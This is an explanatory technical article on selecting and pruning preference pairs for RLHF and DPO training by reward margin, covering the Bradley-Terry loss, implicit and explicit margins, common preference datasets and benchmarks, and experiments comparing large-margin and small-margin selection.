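# Selecting preference pairs by reward margin, difficulty and diversity

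## Preference pairs, margins and what pruning means

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another language model) has marked as better. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs and use them to steer a language model towards answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves.

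Preference pairs are not all equally useful for training. Some are mislabeled, some repeat other pairs, and some contrast two responses that the model already tells apart. Pruning means removing some of the pairs before training, in the hope of using less compute, getting a better model, or both. Most experiments on pruning date from 2024 to 2026. Researchers rank pairs by the gap in quality between the responses, by how hard the pair or the prompt is, by how much a pair duplicates others, or by its measured effect on held-out data. These rules often rank the same pair differently, and much of the difference comes from the formulas that turn a pair into a training signal.

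*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs from a dataset of Reddit post summaries. In the first pair, the writer of the post is seeing a married man. One summary gives his age, leaves out that he is separated from his wife, and ends with a plea for help. The other says that he is separated but still lives with his wife, and that the writer's friends disapprove. All 22 annotators preferred the summary that mentions the separation. In the second pair, both summaries ask whether a road trip across the US should go to childhood places or new ones, and the main difference is that one also asks for the best route. The annotators split 11 to 11. A dataset with one label per pair stores both cases as one chosen and one rejected response, although the first label is nearly certain and the second could just as easily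 have gone the other way.

### How a pair becomes a training signal

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a judge picks response a over response b with probability

P(a over b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 10 to both leaves the probability where it was, so a score of 7 for a single response means nothing by itself.

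To train a reward model, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a language model that they had already taught to write summaries and added a layer that outputs one number. They then minimized the average over all pairs of

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 points behind.

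DPO reaches a similar loss without the extra network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard goal of RLHF: find a model π with high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π for a given reward function has a known form,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

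where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

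DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

DPO's implicit reward is β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which is high for responses that training has made more likely and low for those it has made less likely.

### Two margins

The explicit margin of a pair is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, where the scores come from a separate reward model or from a rater:

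explicit margin = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The implicit margin is the same difference in implicit rewards, which is to say the expression inside the σ of the DPO loss:

implicit margin = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)].

With β at 0.1, an implicit margin of 2 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e^20, about 485 million. Small changes per token (a word or piece of a word) can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. Making each of 200 tokens about 10% more likely is enough.

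Papers define the margins differently, and the differences can reverse a ranking. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign of both margins and leaves β out of the implicit one, which is harmless when ranking by the implicit margin alone. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps β but takes absolute values, which matters more. It gives an example in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model had an implicit margin of −5.5, in favour of the right answer. That pair's implicit margin is one of the smallest in the collection when signs are kept, but one of the largest when they are dropped.

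The two margins also measure different things in practice. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between them on UltraFeedback, a collection that GPT-4 scored. Pairs with high implicit margins had explicit margins ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model agreed closely, so the implicit margin is not just noise, though some agreement was to be expected because both models came from the Llama-3.2 family.

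### A worked example

The sigmoid function enters twice, once for the reliability of the label and once for the size of the training step.

Let the true margin be the gap between the hidden rewards that Bradley-Terry assumes, taken as the better response minus the worse. A judge picks the worse response, and so produces a wrong label, with probability σ(−true margin). The size of the step depends on the model's current implicit margin instead. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

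−β · σ(−implicit margin) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)].

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the model gets the pair right.

| Margin | Chance of a wrong label, if this is the true margin | Weight on the gradient, if this is the model's current margin |
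|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.02 |

The columns match because both are σ(−margin), so they are easy to confuse. A pair that is a near-tie for the model carries about four times the weight of a pair at margin 2 and nearly thirty times that of a pair at margin 4, so the model can learn more from it per step. If the two responses are in truth nearly tied, however, the label is barely better than a guess. A pair can be one kind of near-tie without being the other. For example, any reader can easily choose between the summaries of the post about the married man, but the pair's implicit margin is zero at the start of DPO training, as it is for every pair, because π and π₀ are then the same model.

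One line of algebra combines the two effects. If many judges labelled the same pair, the right labels would push the model one way with weight σ(−current margin) and the wrong ones would push it back with weight σ(current margin). The average push towards the better response comes to

σ(true margin) − σ(current margin).

For a model whose current margin is zero, this value is 0.05 when the true margin is 0.2, 0.38 when it is 2, and 0.48 when it is 4. It drops to zero once the model's margin equals the true one. On this account, the pairs most worth training on have a large true margin and a small current one. This explains only part of the dispute over whether to keep pairs with large or small margins, since Deng and colleagues favour pairs where both margins are large.

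The example is simpler than real data. The weight is not the whole gradient, because the bracket also varies in size from pair to pair. The true margin can't be observed either, so it has to be estimated from a reward model's scores. These estimates can be accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared its reward models' accuracy at each score difference Δ with the predicted 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Models trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Scales differ between reward models, so a margin of 2 from one need not correspond to a margin of 2 from another.

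Many collections also have no human judge. A reward model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score is labelled as preferred. The explicit margin from that reward model is then positive by construction, and a wrong label comes from the reward model's mistakes. Deng and colleagues treat such a mistake as a random error added to the margin, which is more likely to reverse the sign of a small margin than a large one. This holds on average, but reward models also make large mistakes, as the wrong answer with a 6.2-point lead shows.

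### What pruning is, and what it is not

To prune a collection of preference pairs, a researcher scores every pair with a selector, which may be a model or a simple rule, and trains only on the top-scoring share. The size of that share is the retention rate. The result needs to be compared with training on the full set and on a random subset of the same size as the selected one. If a selected 40% and a random 40% both do as well as the full set, the collection was larger than necessary and the selector had no benefit over random choice. Huang and colleagues include a random 40% in their comparison.

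Scoring also takes compute, since the selector has to process the full set. Implicit margins take more compute than explicit ones from an existing reward model, because they require first training a model with DPO. Deng and colleagues limit this compute by training a small model on a small random sample of the collection, then using that model to score the rest.

Choosing which pairs to send to annotators is a different problem from pruning. The selector has to choose before the pairs are labeled, so it cannot use the labels. This saves annotators' time, which pruning cannot do because its pairs are already labeled.

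Pruning also differs from building pairs out of many sampled responses. To build pairs this way, a developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them all, and pairs the best with the worst. Every prompt keeps its pair, and the selection is among the responses. The two methods are often used together. For example, Deng and colleagues prune Llama-UltraFeedback and Mistral-UltraFeedback, which reuse UltraFeedback's prompts with new responses. The Llama or Mistral model generated five responses to each prompt, the reward model PairRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scored became the pair. A pruning experiment on these sets therefore starts from pairs already picked for a large margin. Even so, when Deng and colleagues checked online-generated pairs that had the largest margin under one strong reward model, many were ambiguous according to a second reward model of similar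 quality.

### The collections

TL;DR is the oldest of the four collections that recur in this literature. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI filtered a dump of Reddit posts down to 123,169, collected summaries from several models and from the people who wrote the posts, and hired labellers to pick the better of two summaries. They report 64,832 comparisons, but the released training set has about 92,900. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Gooding and Mansoor report that agreement varied with the type of pair, from about 65% for two samples from the same model to 80% for a model's summary against a human one.

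For Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection (HH), crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and compared two candidate replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply in the helpfulness part. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply is the better one for training. Bai and colleagues started with 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and later added 76,000 more, nearly all on helpfulness. The crowdworkers also marked how strong each preference was, and the researchers left out every comparison at the weakest level, so the public version of HH already excludes its most obvious near-ties. The labels are still noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

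The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), by contrast, contains no machine-written text. It consists of 385,000 pairs of comments, each pair from the same Reddit post, drawn from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to law. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and came later. The ratio of the two scores serves as a margin given by raters, and the dataset's creators suggest training only on pairs above some ratio. They also suggest capping the number of pairs per post, since one comment can appear in many pairs and a model easily overfits to it.

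*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and draws four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. GPT-4 also acts as the judge, rating each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It sees all four responses at once to keep its ratings consistent. The ratings yield 340,025 pairs, each with a margin that is easy to calculate. These margins and the wide spread of response quality make UltraFeedback convenient for testing pruning methods. They also favour margin rules, because many pairs contain responses that differ obviously in quality.

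### The tests

Some experiments train a reward model and others train a language model, so they use different tests. The common test for reward models is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which has 2,985 prompts, each with a verified better and worse response. The prompts are in four sections: chat, hard chat (trick questions and near-miss answers), safety and reasoning. The reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher, so guessing gives 50%. A DPO-trained model can be tested the same way, with its implicit reward as the score. Lambert and colleagues wanted verifiable answers because annotators disagree so much on older test sets, including HH and TL;DR, that no model can exceed 60 to 70% accuracy on them.

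*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, requires a reward model to pick the best of four responses, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Most of its 1,865 prompts are new, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. One of its six domains tests margins directly, using questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should leave a wider gap between correct and incorrect answers than among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues also found that a high score does not guarantee a good language model after RLHF, and that the language model can turn out much worse if the reward model comes from a different model family. A pruning rule that raises RewardBench scores may therefore do little to improve the final chatbot.

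DPO experiments mostly report AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model acts as judge and compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Such judges tend to rate long answers higher, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these predictions with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena-Hard also uses a judge model and a fixed opponent, on 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. Both tests measure how a judge model rates open-ended answers,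 so a gain on them does not by itself show better mathematics or safer refusals.

### Comparing whole collections

The same kind of measurement also works on whole preference datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) propose three ways to characterize a dataset and test them on HH, UltraFeedback and two others, using reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

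They measure the effect of scale as the accuracy a reward model gains each time the training set doubles. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection rose with training set size. It rose most for SafeRLHF, a safety collection, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

To test the effect of label noise, Shen and colleagues flip a random share of the labels and measure how much accuracy remains. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and they call the collections extremely robust. That description is generous for the lower end, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. The 79% comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH, and if such a model started at 70% accuracy, it would end up at about 55%. Random flips also affect clear pairs and near-ties equally, whereas under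 Bradley-Terry the errors of real judges cluster in the near-ties. The experiment does show clearly that as noise increases, the reward model's predicted probabilities drift towards 0.5, so its margins shrink well before its rankings reverse. Anyone who uses those margins to select pairs will notice the noise sooner than someone who only checks accuracy.

Shen and colleagues' third measure, information content, is the contrast between the two responses. They turn each response into a vector with a small embedding model and compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. HH has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, training only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. Such vectors mostly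 capture topic and wording, so two solutions to an equation that differ only in the final digit will have a similarity close to 1, even though one is right and the other wrong.

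## Keeping pairs with a large margin

Many developers drop near-ties and train on pairs whose two responses a reward model scores far apart. They usually do this to reduce label noise, since judges mislabel near-ties far more often than clear pairs. There is also a statistical argument that clear pairs give a more accurate estimate of the loss a reward model should minimize. Experiments mostly support the practice, but the widest available margin is often not the best one.

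### An early result on HH

Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, trained a reward model on HH and used it to score the responses in each pair. In about half of the pairs, the two responses scored less than 1 point apart, and the reward model was least accurate on these pairs. They give two reasons why such pairs are bad for DPO. If the responses are nearly identical, raising the probability of one also raises that of the other, so the two halves of the DPO update largely cancel. People also mislabel similar responses more often, and a wrong label reverses the update.

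To test this, they used a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to sample two new responses to each of about 80,000 HH prompts. They labeled the response with the higher reward model score as preferred, and counted a pair as easy if the scores differed by more than 2. About 20,000 pairs were easy. DPO on these pairs gave a model with an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for DPO on all 80,000. Training on the 60,000 hard pairs gave a worse model than training on the easy ones.

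The lead of 0.048 is small, given that the model scored 0.938 before any preference training. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the results. The comparison also did not include a random subset of 20,000 pairs, which might have done as well. The experiment does show that the other 60,000 pairs added nothing by this measure.

The prompts of the hard pairs were still useful. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF most often uses, needs only prompts, because it samples new responses as it trains and scores them with the reward model. PPO did best with all the prompts. Gou and Nguyen's full method runs DPO on the easy pairs and then PPO on the prompts of the hard ones. It reached a reward of 2.801, compared with 2.513 for PPO alone.

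### The error in the loss

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, derive a rule for dropping near-ties from the reward-model loss. Let p be the probability that a judge prefers y⁺, the better response, so that p is at least 0.5. Let Δ be the reward model's current margin on the pair. If many judges labelled the pair, the average loss would be

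expected loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

Most collections hold one label per pair, so the reward model trains on

empirical loss = −log σ(Δ).

The empirical loss takes no account of how evenly the judges would split. More labels per pair would fix this, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a p of 0.5 to within 10 percentage points takes 97 labels at 95% confidence, and 34 labels even at 75% confidence. They therefore look for pairs on which the two losses are already close. They take the mean squared error (MSE) between the losses over the whole collection and arrive at

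MSE = [Var(p) + (1 − E[p])²] · E[Δ²],

where E is the average over pairs and Var the variance. The first factor is small when judges agree strongly on most pairs (a high average p) and to a similar degree on all of them (a low variance). This is where the title's "high and consistent" comes from. Since nobody observes p, they estimate it as σ(Δ) from a trained reward model, and rank the pairs by

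preference difference = |r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)|,

which is the explicit margin without its sign. Keeping the pairs with the largest preference difference raises the average p and lowers its variance.

The derivation has a gap. Because log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ, the two losses on a single pair differ by (1 − p)Δ, and the exact result is

MSE = E[(1 − p)²Δ²].

To split this into two factors, one has to assume that p and Δ are independent. They can't be independent if p is estimated as σ(Δ). Without that assumption, the formula no longer favours dropping near-ties, as the middle column here shows:

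| Margin Δ, with p = σ(Δ) | Error in the loss, (1 − p)Δ | Error in the gradient, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 1.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A near-tie contributes almost nothing to the error in the loss, because at a margin of zero the loss is the same whichever response is labeled as preferred. The error peaks at a margin of about 1.3, so following the exact formula would mean dropping pairs with margins near that value and keeping those with much smaller or larger margins.

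The conclusion is easier to defend in terms of the gradient, which is what actually changes the model. The derivative of (1 − p)Δ with respect to Δ is 1 − p, and this is largest for ties. The derivation also assumes that the single label always goes to the better response. If it can go to either, the errors cancel on average, and what remains is noise in the gradient with variance p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. A big enough collection would average this noise out, so near-ties are an inefficient source of signal more than a misleading one, at least when judges err as Bradley-Terry assumes. (Deng and colleagues make a different argument for large margins, that noise in the margins shrinks the learned parameters towards zero.)

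### Filtering by preference difference

Lin and colleagues first checked that preference difference tracks agreement between judgments. They had GPT-4 compare each of 512 HH pairs 12 times, and sorted the pairs into fifths by preference difference. In the lowest fifth, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40% of the pairs, and its agreement with the human labels in HH was below 50%. In the highest fifth, it gave the same verdict every time for more than half of the pairs, and agreement with the human labels was 83%. Repeated comparisons measure GPT-4's consistency, which is not quite the same as how much people disagree, so the agreement with human labels is better evidence that near-ties in HH are often mislabelled.

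*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that pairs with a high validation loss did more damage in a version of UltraFeedback with known labelling errors than in a cleaner one.

For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA 3B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They set aside 40,000 of HH's 160,000 training pairs for reinforcement learning and trained an initial reward model on the rest. They used this model to select between 40% and 90% of the pairs, holding the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness constant, and trained a new reward model on each subset. They then trained a language model with PPO against each new reward model and used GPT-4 to compare the language model's answers with the chosen responses in the HH test set. For DPO, they ranked pairs by the implicit margin of a DPO-trained model, again using its absolute value.

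The table gives the win rates in percent, with the retention rate in brackets:

| Model and method | Before preference training | Full set | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B, PPO | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

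The large-margin subsets beat the full set by 5 to 11 points and the random subsets by 6 to 11. Some of this is luck, because each subset score is the best from several retention rates, picked by test score, while the full set was tried only once. The standard error of a win rate is also about 2 points with 512 test prompts. The 5-point gain for OpenLLaMA is therefore weak evidence, but the gains of about 10 points for the two larger models under PPO are too big for luck to explain.

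Performance generally rose as Lin and colleagues removed near-ties, but fell once they kept less than 50 to 60% of the pairs. They suspect that the remaining pairs were by then so uniform that the reward model learned too simple a preference. When they instead kept the pairs with the smallest preference difference, the reward models' accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

The filter keeps some mislabeled pairs. GPT-4 disagreed with 17% of the HH labels even in the fifth of pairs with the largest preference difference. Because preference difference ignores the sign of the margin, a pair also ranks highly when the reward model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

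The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On 1,000 held-out HH pairs, accuracy was about the same at every retention rate, for both large-margin and random subsets. The "calibrated accuracy", which is the accuracy that the reward model's own margins predict under Bradley-Terry, rose as Lin and colleagues removed near-ties and fell as they removed random pairs. They count the rise as an improvement, but with actual accuracy unchanged, it only means that the reward model became more confident, which helps if it was underconfident before and hurts otherwise. The rise is also expected, because a model trained on clearly separated pairs learns to give wide margins. The filtered reward models did not rank held-out pairs any better, yet they produced better language models, possibly because PPO responds to the size of score differences as well as their order, so wider margins give it a stronger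 signal.

### Wide margins when the labels are right

If wrong labels were the only problem with near-ties, near-ties should be as useful as other pairs once every label is correct. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues come close to testing this in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a study for the 2026 ICLR conference. They assume access to an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition, and measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two scores. They then train reward models, as well as models using DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt.

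Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially for smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full set with a fifth of the post-training compute, not counting the compute needed to score the pairs. The advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. The abstract does not name the models or datasets or give the noise levels, so it is hard to judge how well the result would apply to a dataset like HH. If the oracle also sets the labels, mislabelling cannot explain why the hard pairs did worse.

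Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on wrong labels. In the pairs they study, an oracle picks the best of N sampled responses to a prompt, and the rejected response is drawn from the others, so every label is correct. Raising N widens the margins, since the best of 16 responses tends to be further ahead of the rejected one than the better of 2.

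Their cleanest result is for a rejected response drawn independently of the chosen one. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on such pairs learns

r(x, y) = log [P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)] + c(x),

where P_base is the probability that the sampling model produces y, P_best the probability that y comes out as the best of N, and c(x) a constant for the prompt. This reward puts all responses in the correct order whatever N is. The margin between two responses, however, grows in proportion to N. Let F(y) be the share of the sampling model's responses that are no better than y. Each additional candidate adds about log [F(y) / F(y′)] to the margin between y and y′. For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 45th, that is log 2, or 0.69 per candidate.

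A reward model trained on limited data gets every score slightly wrong, but the wider the margin between two responses, the larger the error needed to flip their order. Large margins should therefore help most when pairs are scarce. Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from Llama-3.1 8B and a strong reward model as the oracle. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 responses per prompt gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller set needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses.

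Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, make a related claim about training speed. They derive an upper limit on how large the DPO gradient can still be after a given number of steps, and argue that the limit is lower if training samples more of the pairs on which both the explicit and the implicit margin are large. The part of the limit that depends on the sampling is

1 + μγc₀,

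where γ is the share of these large-margin pairs, μ is how often training samples them relative to uniform sampling, and c₀ is a negative constant. The theorem as printed restricts μ to values between 0 and 1. With those values, training samples large-margin pairs less often than uniform sampling would, and the limit goes up. The claim does hold for μ above 1, so the printed range is probably a mistake.

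Even the corrected theorem only weakly supports selecting large margins. The constant c₀ is negative because the DPO loss is flatter where the implicit margin is large. The gradient can therefore shrink faster simply because the model already separates these pairs and has little left to learn from them. The theorem also implies nothing about the quality of the final model.

### How wide is too wide

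Pruning makes it hard to isolate the effect of margin size, because a stricter threshold also leaves fewer pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building new pairs with different margins for the same prompts. Every prompt keeps one pair, so the amount of data stays constant.

A common recipe pairs the best of several sampled responses with the worst. When Llama-3 8B Instruct was trained on such pairs, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though more samples should give better chosen responses and wider margins.

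To find out why, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards (σ here is not the sigmoid function). They picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They then trained a separate DPO model on each of the 21 possible pairings, for each of four starting models from the Llama-3 and Mistral families, which made 84 trained models in all.

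Pairing μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3 8B Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the standard recipe with 5 samples. Repeating the experiment on the same model with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern in more detail. The numbers are length-controlled win rates in percent, and the model scored 23.8% before DPO.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest reward | Chosen: near μ + 2σ |
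|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Near μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Pairs with small margins gave the worst results. When the chosen response was the highest-scoring one and the rejected response was near μ + 2σ, DPO barely improved on the starting model. The training loss for this pairing stalled, which suggests that the model could hardly tell the two responses apart. Performance varied little across larger margins, except at the extreme. With the highest-scoring response still as the chosen one, moving the rejected response from μ − 2σ up to μ lowered performance by less than 1 point, although it removed a large part of the margin. Replacing the response near μ − 2σ with the lowest-scoring one lowered performance by 7 points or more.

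Xiao and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, because pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue that −log σ(margin), where σ is the sigmoid, flattens out at wide margins and leaves little to learn. This argument wrongly puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss. DPO uses those scores only to decide which response is chosen, and the margin in its loss is the implicit one. A more likely explanation is that the worst of several hundred responses is an outlier, such as a broken or off-topic answer or one that the reward model has badly misjudged. A model can learn to avoid such answers without getting better at writing good ones.

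Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected one, so the rejected response needs few samples. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. For a normal distribution, the expected minimum of 5 samples is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but this hardly matters on a plateau. With their recipe, win rates rose for all four models as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight dip for Llama-3 8B Instruct after 100. The gain is modest for the compute involved. Llama-3 8B Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt, while earlier work had reported 48.2% for standard DPO with 5 samples.

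Pukdee and colleagues describe another drawback of wide margins: they narrow the range of comparisons in the dataset. As N grows, the chosen response is nearly always one of the very best. If the rejected response is the worst of N, almost every pair compares the top of the range with the bottom, and the reward model is trained on few examples of how a mediocre response compares with a decent one. In a synthetic test with a known reward function, this drawback eventually outweighed the benefit. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did as well as larger values or better, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback, however, N = 2 caught up with larger values but never overtook them, so for real data the loss of variety is so far mostly a theoretical concern. The researchers suggest that the UltraFeedback test pairs depend less on covering the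 whole range.

Pukdee and colleagues also found that the most useful range of quality depends on the task. The learned margin between two responses is wider if the sampling model often produces responses of intermediate quality. On a safety dataset, where the reward model has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, accuracy rose when they added more low-scoring responses. Adding more high-scoring responses lowered accuracy there and on grade-school math problems, where the reward model has to separate correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

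### A fixed threshold in practice

Developers often replace the ranking with a minimum score gap. For the helpfulness part of its DPO data, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reportedly required a gap of at least 2 between a judge model's scores for the two responses. The paper describes two Japanese language models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The project builds its training data only with models under open-source licences, so the judge could not be Claude, Llama or one of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

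A threshold is simpler than a ranking because developers can apply it to each pair as it arrives. However, they can't directly set the share of pairs they keep, which depends on the judge's scale and on how much the responses vary. Gou and Nguyen also used a threshold of 2, on their reward model's scale, and kept about a quarter of their pairs. On a judge's scale of 1 to 10, the same threshold could keep far more or far fewer. A minimum gap also doesn't exclude the extreme pairs that hurt performance in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. This is a minor problem when each pair comes from a handful of samples, but a larger one when it comes from hundreds.

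## Keeping pairs with a small margin

Keeping only pairs with large margins guards against wrong labels, but it can also discard the pairs a model would learn most from. When a model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, further training on that pair changes the model little. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) therefore recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. It reports that training on 10% of a dataset, selected this way, often produces a better model than training on the full set. The results show a benefit over random selection, but the cause is probably not the one the paper gives.

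### Scoring and sorting the pairs

The method needs two checkpoints of one language model, from before and after preference training. Qi and colleagues use a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3 8B model and the same model after several rounds of DPO. Each checkpoint computes the probability of the chosen and the rejected response in every pair, which takes four passes per pair. These probabilities give the implicit margin. Qi and colleagues then keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

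They used the selected pairs to train models other than the selector. They trained reward models from Gemma-2 2B and ran DPO on a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, so one round of scoring can be reused for several target models.

Scoring the pairs takes most of the time. On Skywork, a collection of 77,000 synthetic pairs, scoring plus DPO on the selected 10% took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the full set. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training took only about 13 of the 83 minutes, which is all the time a random 10% would have needed.

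### Results on four collections

The table gives results in percent for SHP, UltraFeedback, Skywork and RLHFlow, a synthetic collection of 100,000 pairs. The reward-model columns show overall accuracy on RewardBench, and the DPO columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The Tulu 3 model had a win rate of 2.6% before DPO.

| Collection | Reward model: smallest 10% | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: full set | DPO: smallest 10% | DPO: random 10% | DPO: full set |
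|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

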